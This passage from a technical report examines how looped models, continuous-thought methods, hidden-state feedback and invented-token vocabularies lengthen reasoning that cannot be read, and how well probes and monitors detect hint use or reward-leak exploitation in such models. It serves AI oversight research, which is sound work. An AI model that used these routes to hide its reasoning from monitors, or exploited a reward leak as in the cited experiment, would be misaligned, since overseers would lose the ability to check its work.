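With r loops, a token goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 132 layers for 32 loops and 260 for 64. Huginn's vectors hold 5,280 numbers, and its training texts were 4,096 tokens long. The formula from Sheffield and colleagues therefore gives 4 × 13 + 12 + 17 = 81 steps per layer, and total depths of 132 × 81 = 10,692 and 260 × 81 = 21,060. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the formula describes a standard transformer and leaves out Huginn's extra normalization and the adapter that combines e with the state in each loop.

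Huginn's depth is below the open-model maximum of 17,000 at 32 loops and above it at 52, when the model runs 212 layers. With the same weights, it runs only 20 layers at four loops and has a depth of 1,620, less than a third of the 60-layer example model's. Because the maximum depth depends on the number of loops, asking developers to report or limit it is awkward. Huginn can also share its KV cache between loops in a way that makes hidden paths even longer.

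### Accuracy with more loops

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens and tested it with different loop counts. These are its percentage scores on four multiple-choice tests:

| Test | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
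| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

On the easy SciQ questions, eight loops were nearly enough. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the model needed 16 loops to do noticeably better than chance. Extra loops were more useful with longer prompts. The preprint of *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that gains on ARC-Challenge levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no solved examples, and after 32 loops when it had 25 to 50.

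Looping made the largest relative difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Huginn scored zero with one loop and about 35% with 32. Geiping and colleagues also trained a second model with the same number of parameters that ran its core only once. After 180 billion training tokens, this model scored 1.8% and the looped model scored 9.0%. But the looped model ran 132 layers per token and the other ran eight, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding 124 ordinary layers to the second model would have helped as much.

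In these GSM8K tests, Huginn also wrote out its working. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told it to give only the final answer, and it scored 3.1% with four loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written working and 64 loops, it scored 24.9% under the same strict marking. At 256 loops, Huginn runs 1,028 layers and has a depth of about 83,000, nearly five times the open-model maximum, but it still solved few of the problems without written working.

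That is the clearest example so far of the gap between a model's maximum depth and the reasoning it can actually do. Huginn is weak by current standards, so a stronger model might make better use of the same number of loops.

### Ouro and Loopie

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Most of the team worked at ByteDance or at universities. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, with no separate prelude or coda. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48, and both run the stack four times.

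After each loop, a small exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop. The user sets a threshold, and the model stops once the accumulated probability passes it. During training, a gate like this tends to put most of the probability on the last loop, because later loops get more of the training signal, improve further and so get even more of it. Zhu and colleagues added a reward for spreading the probability over all the loops. They then froze the language model and trained the gate to stop when another loop no longer improved the prediction. Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when it ran all four.

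The smaller Ouro model scored 78.9% on GSM8K, while Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters, scored 72.9%. On MMLU, which depends more on stored knowledge, Ouro scored lower, with 67.4% against 73.2%.

A user can run Ouro for more loops than it had in training, but its answers get worse. The "Thinking" version in this table writes a chain of thought as well as looping:

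| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

The last two rows cover mathematics competitions, where scores may fall faster because small errors accumulate over a long written solution. Huginn's performance levels off instead of collapsing, probably because its training included many different loop counts. For Ouro, the deepest setting that works well is close to the one its developers used in training.

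Loopie is larger and loops fewer times. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models from IQuest Research. The larger has 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active on each token. A three-layer Ouro looped twice would run its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, while a three-layer Loopie would run them in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The depth is the same, but a model that repeats each layer immediately is easier to spread over many chips. In the smaller Loopie, this order also gave better benchmark scores after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

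The table compares depths, using the same formula and the longest texts in each model's published training stages (4,096 tokens for Huginn, about 65,000 for Ouro and 131,000 for Loopie):

| Model | Stored layers | Loops | Layers run | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 32 | 132 | 10,700 |
| Huginn | 8 | 64 | 260 | 21,100 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 | 7,400 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 | 14,800 |
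| Loopie 20B | 27 | 2 | 54 | 4,400 |

Loopie, the largest model, is the shallowest, and its depth of 4,400 is less than that of the ordinary 60-layer example. Gao and colleagues started from an unlooped 48-layer design whose depth by this formula is about 3,700. Loopie is 18% deeper, which is less than the 22% that ordinary scaling might add to the depth of leading models each year. A monitor can therefore infer little about a model's depth just from knowing that it is looped. Sheffield and colleagues make the same point with the example of a developer who replaces a 120-layer model with 60 layers run twice, which leaves the depth unchanged. But they add that if looping did double a model's depth, the increase would equal years of ordinary growth.

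### What limits the number of loops

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the time to generate each token grows with the number of loops, and that a standard KV cache stores separate keys and values for every loop.

Loops also increase the compute needed for training. Gao and colleagues argue that a looped model should be compared with an ordinary model that takes as much compute to train. They suggest a model of about 10.4 billion parameters for Ouro 2.6B with four loops, and one of 112 billion for Huginn. The Huginn figure looks too high, because only 1.5 billion of its parameters are in the core and Geiping and colleagues backpropagated through only the last eight loops. They put its training compute close to that of a 32-billion-parameter transformer.

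Many loops can also make training unstable. Huginn's first large run stalled because the repeated core mixed the tokens together until every token had the same state. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop and predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32, despite a nominal depth of over 10,000. The third run worked after Geiping and colleagues changed the normalization and lowered the learning rate.

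Ouro began with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so Zhu and colleagues cut it to four. They made the larger version by duplicating the 24 layers, so it runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192, the same as the unstable version's 24 layers run eight times. The number of layers run therefore can't fully explain the instability, although they changed other training settings too.

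Repeating the same weights is a likelier cause. In an ordinary deep network, the updates from different layers partly cancel out, so their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. A repeated core tends to push the state in the same direction every time. *Loop-μP* (2026) derives a correction that divides each update by the number of loops. With 16 loops, the usual rule for extra depth would divide by only 4, and the state would grow as loops are added.

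Other groups have found different ways to stabilize training. *Parcae* (2026) limits how strongly the core can amplify its state from one loop to the next. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, begin training with a core that leaves its input unchanged. Small models with eight loops can still be unstable, and *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) excludes three such runs, all with 300 million parameters, from its results. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), which tests mixture-of-experts models at effective depths of up to 60 layers, also reports runs that never recovered from a loss spike.

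*Parcae* finds that, even in a stable model, the benefit of adding loops after training approaches a ceiling along an exponential curve. But it also finds that the best use of a larger training budget is to increase the loops and the data together. If that holds for much bigger models, loop counts may be low today partly because training budgets are limited.

### Is one more loop worth one more layer?

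Four layers run twice have the same measured depth as eight separate layers, but the looped version has half the parameters, so it can't be equally good at everything.

Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies and found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of information per parameter, so looping four times did not increase how many facts a model could store. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on a 4-layer model looped up to 12 times. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that such models came close to ordinary models of the same depth on reasoning-heavy tasks. On the simplest reasoning tasks, looping had 1.19 times the effect of adding depth. Kohli and colleagues note that looped models were worse at memorization and text prediction.

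Looped models may predict text as well as ordinary transformers if their loops are better connected. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a modified looped design with ordinary transformers of the same depth at three sizes. The looped models had 40 to 56% as many parameters, not counting the vocabulary, and their loss was slightly lower at every size, by 0.005 to 0.039.

Gao and colleagues found loops less useful in their own small models. They compared repeating every layer N times with having N times as many layers. After training on 250 billion tokens, the models with more layers scored better on general benchmarks. Among the looped models, adding the second loop helped most. The models with more layers also had more parameters, so this is a hard test for looping.

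The full-sized Loopie beat its unlooped reference design, which had 30 billion parameters, after about 600 billion tokens. But Gao and colleagues gave the two models equal training time, not equal computation. Loopie stored fewer layers, which left memory free for larger batches that used the chips more efficiently. By a rough estimate, it did 1.42 times as much computation in its layers as the reference model. The result makes looping attractive to a developer who pays for chips by the hour, but it doesn't show that looping is better than using separate layers for the same amount of computation.

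Loops do best when a model has to apply the same knowledge again and again. Zhu and colleagues gave small models nested arithmetic expressions and made them answer at once, with no working. Every model in this table ran 12 layers:

| Model | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, 2 loops | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, 4 loops | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
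| 2 layers, 6 loops | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

On the hardest expressions, three layers looped four times did far better than 12 separate layers, despite having a quarter of the layer weights. Six layers looped twice had no such advantage.

Kohli and colleagues explain why this might happen, using the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The model has to identify John Lennon first and then his wife. If an ordinary model stores facts about Lennon only in its early layers, it can't retrieve them once it has identified him in a later layer. A looped model can run those early layers again and retrieve the facts then.

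One experiment trained models on 40,000 facts about invented entities. The training data included chains of two facts, but 5% of the facts appeared only on their own, and the test required the models to chain those. An ordinary 8-layer model never learned to do this, however long it trained. It could often identify the entity linking the two facts but then failed at the second step. A 4-layer model looped twice, which has the same depth, did learn. *DiscoLoop* (2026) also compares looped models with stacks of separate layers on two-step questions, and attributes the looped models' better generalization to a bias against memorizing the answer in a single loop.

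Kohli and colleagues then trained 4-layer models on longer and longer chains. With eight loops, a model learned chains of up to 16 facts, or one fact for every two layers it ran. Given more loops after training, it could handle chains of 24. A model trained with a random number of loops between two and eight learned chains of more than 20. Beyond about 15 loops, more loops stopped helping the model on unfamiliar lengths because its confidence in the right answer gradually fell, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

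At one step for every two layers, Huginn's 132 layers would allow 66 dependent steps, but the tests by Lu and colleagues suggest it performs far fewer. The most likely reason is training. Kohli's models were trained only on facts and chains, whereas a long hidden calculation seldom helps predict ordinary text. Reinforcement learning might teach a general model to use its loops for such calculations. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro without significant gains, partly because fast text-generation software is designed to run the same layers for every token.

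How loops compare with layers therefore depends on the task. Extra loops don't help a model remember more, but they can let it carry out a longer chain of reasoning than the same number of separate layers would. NLS depth counts loops and layers equally, so it could understate the risk that looping poses for monitoring.

### Trying to read the loops

Each loop reuses the same layers, so researchers might hope to follow a calculation from one loop to the next. Lu and colleagues tried to do this in Huginn with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which passes each intermediate vector through Huginn's two closing layers before the output head.

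The decoded words depended on both the layer and the lens. After the fourth layer of the core, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse" for an arithmetic question, while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens often gave digits and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". A monitor using the wrong lens would conclude that Huginn was not calculating.

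They then used the better lens at each layer to examine 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should have become prominent before the answer, 7. Instead both rose early, with 7 ahead from the start. The order often reversed briefly around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model was checking its answer against the intermediate result.

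This is fairly weak evidence against hidden step-by-step reasoning. Huginn got only 19% of the original 2,000 questions right, and may have remembered the answers to many of the easy ones. Lu and colleagues also read only the last token's state, so they would have missed a 6 stored at an earlier position.

In a short project published on BlueDot Impact's blog, a researcher used similar methods on Huginn and saw decoded answers change from wrong to right over successive loops. This shows that loops can revise an answer, but the improving guesses aren't necessarily reasoning steps.

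Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's states. For many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point. For others, including the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, it moved in a repeating orbit, and for a few it drifted steadily in one direction, which the model could use to count loops. In a question that Huginn refused to answer, the state took longest to settle around the word "wrong". The plots cover only a few selected tokens, and the paper's main experiments don't alter an orbit to see whether the answer changes.

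Kohli and colleagues had more success with the logit lens in their small models. When a question required two facts, the middle entity became readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. But every entity had its own token and the models had no other task, so their hidden steps were unusually easy to identify.

The number of loops might also be informative. When Kohli and colleagues let their model stop once its prediction was both stable and confident, it used more loops on longer chains of steps. When it checked only for stability, as Huginn does, it often stopped too soon. Huginn used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, although the mathematics presumably needs more calculation. A high loop count in ordinary text could therefore mean uncertainty rather than a long chain of steps.

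Ouro seems easier to read because its training applies the output head after every loop. If people could reliably understand the state at each of those points, the longest hidden stretch in the larger model would be one loop, with a depth of about 3,700 instead of 14,800. But those states don't count as readable under Redwood's rules, because they are vectors and training backpropagates through them. The output head may also miss intermediate results such as the 102, as with exit training.

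Zhu and colleagues present Ouro's loops as a faithful trace of its reasoning. By their definition, reasoning is faithful only if changing it would change the answer. They say they could not test this by manipulating the hidden states, so they gave Ouro 1,000 pairs of Quora questions, asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing, and read off a provisional answer after each loop. The answer after loop 2 matched the answer after loop 4 in only 36.1% of pairs. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, by contrast, a simple classifier could predict the eventual answer almost perfectly from the model's internal state. They take this to mean that the model's written reasoning had little effect.

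The disagreement between loops shows that the later ones affect the answer, but not that the earlier answers explain the final one. With two possible labels, a random guess would match the final answer half the time, and Ouro's answer after loop 2 usually didn't match it. This also weakens the case for another of the paper's proposals, which is to screen drafts from an early loop for harmful content before the later loops finish. An intervention would be a better test of faithfulness and should be possible. Researchers could swap Ouro's loop states between questions, as Brauer and colleagues did with filler tokens.

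A classifier may work perfectly on loop states even if the loops contribute nothing to its accuracy. Fatima (2026), in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input contained a leak the model could exploit for reward. Linear probes (simple classifiers) applied to the state at each loop all separated the cases perfectly, scoring 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing.

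Fatima had also planned two control tests. One applied probes to the model before reinforcement learning on the task, and the other gave probes only the input vectors, before any loop had run. Both also scored 1.0, and a single yes-or-no feature recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99. The probes needed only to recognize the leak, so their perfect scores are not evidence that they detected anything the model worked out while looping. A plan formed during the loops might leave no such sign in the input. Fatima identifies three other kinds of exploit for which probes at particular loops should detect more than probes on the input alone, and recommends that every such study include input-only probes.

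## Hidden state carried from one token to the next

At 32 loops, Huginn runs 132 layers for every token. With an ordinary KV cache, no hidden path is longer than 132 layers, however long the answer is, because the result of a late loop can't feed into the early loops of a later token. Some designs remove this restriction by feeding a result from near the top of the network back in near the bottom at the next token, without turning it into text. The longest hidden path then grows with the length of the answer.

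Brown-Cohen and colleagues picture this as a question of which way a path can move through the grid of tokens and layers. In a standard transformer, a path gains depth only by going up. Recurrent layers calculate each token's state from the previous token's, so steps to the right add depth too. If the top layer feeds the first one, a path can also go down and climb all the layers again. For L layers, T tokens and vectors of width D, the bounds grow like this:

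| Design | Growth of hidden depth | 60 layers, 1,000 tokens, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 60 |
| General recurrent layers | (L + T) × log D | 1,060 |
| Top layer feeds the first layer | L × T × (log T + log D) | 60,000 |

In the last row, T counts only the tokens or steps that pass hidden state onwards.

### A looped model with a shared cache

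Storing separate keys and values for every loop takes a lot of memory. A developer can save some by giving the cache fewer slots than there are loops and reusing them. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots:

1. On the first token, loops 1 to 5 fill slots 1 to 5.
2. Loops 6 to 10 then overwrite them, so slot 1 now holds keys and values from loop 6.
3. On the second token, loop 1 looks in slot 1 and finds the first token's loop-6 result.
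4. The second token carries that result up to its own loop 6 and writes it to slot 1, where the third token's loop 1 finds it.

Going from loop 1 to loop 6 takes five loops, so each token after the first adds five loops to the path. Over T tokens, the longest path is 10 + 5 × (T − 1) loops, or 505 for 100 tokens. With a separate slot for every loop, the longest path would be 10 loops. If the number of loops is a multiple of the number of slots, the gain per token is the number of loops minus the number of slots.

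This happens only when the model processes tokens one after another. Software usually processes a prompt's tokens in parallel, so every token has finished loop 1 before any token starts loop 6. The path therefore grows with the length of the answer but hardly at all with the length of the prompt.

Huginn's loops can share cache slots without extra training. With 16 slots, for example, loop 17 overwrites loop 1. With only four slots, Huginn scored 5.86 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 5.63 for the standard cache, so sharing did no visible harm. At 32 loops and four slots, each token adds 28 loops to the path, which is 112 layers or about 9,100 steps of depth. By the second token of an answer, Huginn's depth would be about 19,800 steps, above the open-model maximum of 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues note that the depth of the shared-cache version grows in proportion to the number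 of tokens.

Huginn can also start each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers, which lengthens the path even more, adding all 32 loops for every token. In practice, this mainly saves time, cutting the average number of loops a token needs by one or two. It may not carry much reasoning, because Huginn's training makes the state follow much the same course wherever it starts, which should erase most of what came from the previous token.

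These options show that the loop count alone doesn't limit a looped model's hidden depth, which also depends on which loops can read which cache entries. They don't show that Huginn reasons across tokens in secret. Huginn was trained with a separate cache entry for each loop and a random start, so training gave it no incentive to learn to use these routes.

### Continuous thoughts

Coconut, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, sends hidden state back to the first layer. After a marker that opens the reasoning, the model uses the vector from its last layer as the next input instead of choosing a token. It repeats this for several steps, called continuous thoughts, and then goes back to writing text. In the bottle puzzle, a vector containing the 102 could return to layer 1, and all the layers would then be available for the subtraction, as if the model had written "102".

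*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes Coconut's training as a curriculum that gradually replaces written reasoning with vectors. These vectors don't count as readable under Redwood's rules, so each one adds the depth of a whole forward pass. In the 60-layer example model, 100 of them would give a depth of about 516,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same kind of bound but leave open whether the logit lens could make such vectors readable.

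Later methods follow the same plan with different training. In CODI, one model learns to answer both with written reasoning and with continuous thoughts, and training pushes its internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and commonsense multiple-choice questions (ECQA). The latent versions had six thoughts each:

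| Reasoning before the answer | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| Written | 61.9% | 62.9% |

On mathematics, six vectors gave CODI about four-fifths of the benefit of written reasoning. On the commonsense questions, no kind of reasoning helped.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

Coconut replaces written reasoning, but a model can also keep writing and pass hidden state along beside the text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, built a model that does this at every token. Ordinarily, the first layer receives only e, the vector that represents the token just chosen. Here it receives a combination of e and h, the last layer's vector from the previous step:

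input = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The hidden vector supplies the content, and the token only scales it up or down. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the vector carries 1,536 numbers back to the first layer, where a token alone would carry about 17 bits.

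Wang and colleagues point out that this feedback does not increase the total serial depth of writing an answer. An ordinary 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens also runs 60,000 layers in sequence, but it produces a readable token every 60 layers. The full-bandwidth model adds a second path that bypasses the tokens, so the opaque serial depth grows from 60 layers to 60,000.

Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives the 1-billion-parameter model a depth of about 1,740 per pass, although it has only 24 layers. After ten tokens, its depth exceeds the open-model maximum of 17,000. The text may still count as readable under Redwood's rules, but that doesn't lower the depth, because the hidden state passes from one token to the next without going through the text.

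Training is the hard part, because processing each token requires the previous token's final vector, whereas ordinary transformers train quickly by processing all the tokens of a text at once. Wang and colleagues approximate this sequential process with repeated passes over the whole text. The first pass is ordinary. Each later pass takes the vectors from the pass before, shifts them one position to the right and feeds them in at the bottom. Most of the training uses a single pass, with extra passes added only near the end. A model trained with one and two passes became unstable when it ran for longer. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this.

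The table shows results after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The two middle columns show the same full-bandwidth model, first with the feedback off and then with it on. That model was trained on 400 billion tokens, and its extra passes raised pretraining computation to about 1.5 times that of the ordinary model in the first column.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
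|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

Switching on the feedback improved results on all four tests by a modest 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points, and it adds almost no computation when the model runs. It would appeal most to a developer who has spare computing power but is running out of good training text.

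The feedback also shortened the written reasoning in many cases, at least before instruction tuning and when the prompt had no solved examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect faded after tuning because the tuning examples came from ordinary models, which have to write everything out. If that is right, training the model on its own answers could bring back the shorter reasoning. They acknowledge that their design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder and propose monitoring the hidden states directly.

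### How much of the long path the model uses

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that bears on this question, although its purpose was practical. When a user resumes an old conversation, the software may have only the text and need to rebuild the KV cache. Rebuilding it exactly requires processing the answer one token at a time. They tried using a few parallel passes instead, on four mathematics answers that averaged 420 tokens.

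Three passes reproduced the stored keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the model's top choice for the next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Four passes reduced the error to about 1.1%. A single pass using the true hidden vectors still left about 1% rounding error, so four passes were nearly as accurate as the method could be.

The hidden path through such an answer is in principle 420 passes of 24 layers each, or about 10,000 layers long. When the written tokens were available, four passes, or 96 layers, gave almost the same result. The hidden state at any point evidently depended on the text and the last few steps of feedback, not on a long hidden calculation running from the start of the answer. This suggests that the model used about a hundredth of its maximum depth, though four answers from one small model are limited evidence.

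The training method probably explains this. With k passes, a hidden vector can influence inputs at most k − 1 tokens later, so training with three passes teaches the model to use feedback across two tokens. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds this kind of feedback to models that have already finished pretraining. It uses six passes because models trained with few passes got worse as the number of passes approached the number involved in generating text. Developers can therefore give an existing model a long hidden path without training a new one from scratch. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) also lets the model take extra hidden steps between visible tokens. With two such steps, the path would gain three forward passes for every visible token.

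Reinforcement learning could matter more than the number of passes. During this training, the model generates its own answers using the real token-by-token feedback, so rewards could favour answers that happened to depend on a longer hidden calculation. Wang and colleagues discuss how such training might work but did not try it.

### Reasoning in an invented vocabulary

A model can also pass information through tokens that have no meaning to people. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo at IBM Research call their version Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They add new tokens to the vocabulary, with names like "token A" and "token B", and train the model to write a short string of them in place of its reasoning.

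The invented tokens start out meaningless, so the model has to learn a use for them. In the first stage of training, it sees a question, a written chain of thought, some invented tokens and the answer. The invented tokens can attend to the written reasoning but the answer can't, so anything useful in the reasoning has to reach the answer through the vectors at the invented tokens. In the next stage, the model generates the invented tokens from the question alone. Ramji and colleagues repeat these two stages and then use reinforcement learning to reward token strings that lead to good answers.

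They report up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens with comparable performance on mathematics, instruction following and questions that combine several facts. If the 60-layer model replaced 1,000 tokens of written reasoning with 86 invented ones, its total serial computation would fall by a factor of nearly 12. But its hidden depth would rise from 5,160 to about 444,000 (86 × 5,160), because Redwood's rules don't count invented tokens as readable.

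Invented tokens are a much narrower channel than Coconut's vectors. One token from a vocabulary of 512 carries only nine bits back to the first layer, and a monitor can at least record which tokens appeared. Sheffield and colleagues considered a rule that would treat any small enough channel as readable. The rule would give invented tokens the same low depth as ordinary written reasoning, which they thought might be unfortunate because the tokens could be hard to monitor. They also suspect that Coconut-style vectors would become useful at a smaller training scale than invented tokens would.

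Ramji and colleagues found that the model uses a few of its tokens very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. They take this as a sign that the tokens stand for meaningful concepts, but uneven use alone doesn't establish that. To compile a dictionary of the tokens, someone would have to show that each token has the same function every time it appears.

### Why Mamba is shallower than other recurrent networks

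Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for general recurrent layers grows with every token, but Sheffield and colleagues find only a moderate increase for Mamba and DeltaNet, two popular recurrent designs. The results are consistent because both designs have the kind of shortcut that limits the depth of Kimi-K3, which uses a form of DeltaNet.

In Mamba, each number s in the state changes according to a simple rule:

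sₜ = aₜ × sₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The values aₜ and bₜ depend only on the current token, not on the state. Suppose one token doubles the state and adds 3, and the next triples it and adds 1. Together, the two updates turn s into 3 × (2s + 3) + 1 = 6s + 10, which is one update of the same form. A circuit can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 tokens, this takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

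An older kind of recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to the state at every token. Two of these updates usually can't be combined into a single update of the same form, so nobody has a general method for computing a later state without computing each state in between.

DeltaNet updates are more powerful because the numbers in the state can affect one another. The value aₜ becomes a matrix, so merging two updates means multiplying matrices, which requires long sums. With matrices 128 numbers wide, each round of merging takes about 8 steps. A text of 131,072 tokens takes 17 rounds, or roughly 136 steps per layer. That is more than the 86 steps per layer in the 60-layer model, but far fewer than 131,072. Software usually runs both designs one token at a time when generating text, but this doesn't change what they can compute.

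A model can also carry information forward by changing its own weights while it answers, which researchers call test-time training. Sheffield and colleagues count each update towards hidden depth because the weights can store results that nobody can read. They say a different definition might reasonably exempt the simplest version, which trains the model to predict the text it is reading. They worry more about versions in which earlier training has shaped the model to make its updates as useful as possible. That training could teach the model to store information in its weights for its own later use.

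### Monitoring models that don't write their reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues used the small Llama models to test how much worse a monitor performs without the written reasoning. They asked each question twice, once normally and once with a correct hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted an answer as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the one suggested. The monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on it.

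The latent models at first ignored the hints or did worse with them. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further on examples with hints and saved versions that relied on the hints to different degrees. By the end, every model answered more than 93% of the hinted questions correctly.

They tried several monitors. For one, they gave the written reasoning to Qwen3-14B, a larger language model, with only a prompt describing what to look for. They trained other language models on labelled examples to read either the monitored model's ordinary output or a translation of its continuous thoughts, made with the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. They also used labelled examples to train a probe on the activations at the answer.

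The table gives AUROC scores for the trained monitors. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores an answer that relied on the hint higher than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing. The monitors were not trained on SVAMP, another set of mathematics questions, or SIQA, another set of commonsense questions. The GSM8K and ECQA scores come from adding the drops that Ferreira and colleagues report to the SVAMP and SIQA scores.

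| Model | What the monitor uses | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
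| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On GSM8K, the probes did about equally well on every model. Written reasoning helped a text monitor there because the hint often left a visible contradiction. In 79% of the answers that relied on a hint, the final answer didn't match the last calculation, compared with 4% of the others. On ECQA, the model could usually write something that supported the hinted option, and the figures were 26% and 7%. When Ferreira and colleagues created more mismatches by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

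They conclude that, in this setup, monitoring depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or latent.

SIM-CoT's decoder shows why text translated from a model's hidden reasoning needs careful interpretation. When asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the model chose Fort Knox, but the decoder produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house", the same sentence it produced for a question about snakes. On mathematics, however, the translations often contained numbers from the right calculation.

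### How far the result reaches

The conclusion holds for these experiments, but they provide little evidence about long hidden reasoning. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, and a model can do it in a single forward pass. The latent models had 16 layers and six thoughts, so they ran only about a hundred layers in sequence before answering. The continuous thoughts may have had no effect on the commonsense questions. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing them doesn't lower accuracy on such questions.

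The monitors may also have been detecting how hard a question was for the model, rather than whether it used the hint. The hints were always correct, so a model that nearly always follows them relies on one mainly when it would otherwise have got the question wrong. A monitor could then score well by judging difficulty. That would explain how a monitor that saw only the question and the answer reached 0.87 on GSM8K for a model that did no reasoning. A probe on activations from before the model had read the hint would help separate the two explanations, much as Fatima's input-only probes did for looped models.

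Written reasoning can also be monitored without labelled examples, an advantage that doesn't show up when comparing trained monitors. Qwen3-14B scored about 0.88 on GSM8K just by reading the reasoning, while every monitor that used continuous thoughts or activations had to learn from examples of the exact behaviour it was looking for. A developer worried about a plan that nobody has seen before won't have such examples. On SIQA, where the questions were different but the behaviour was the same, the probe for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

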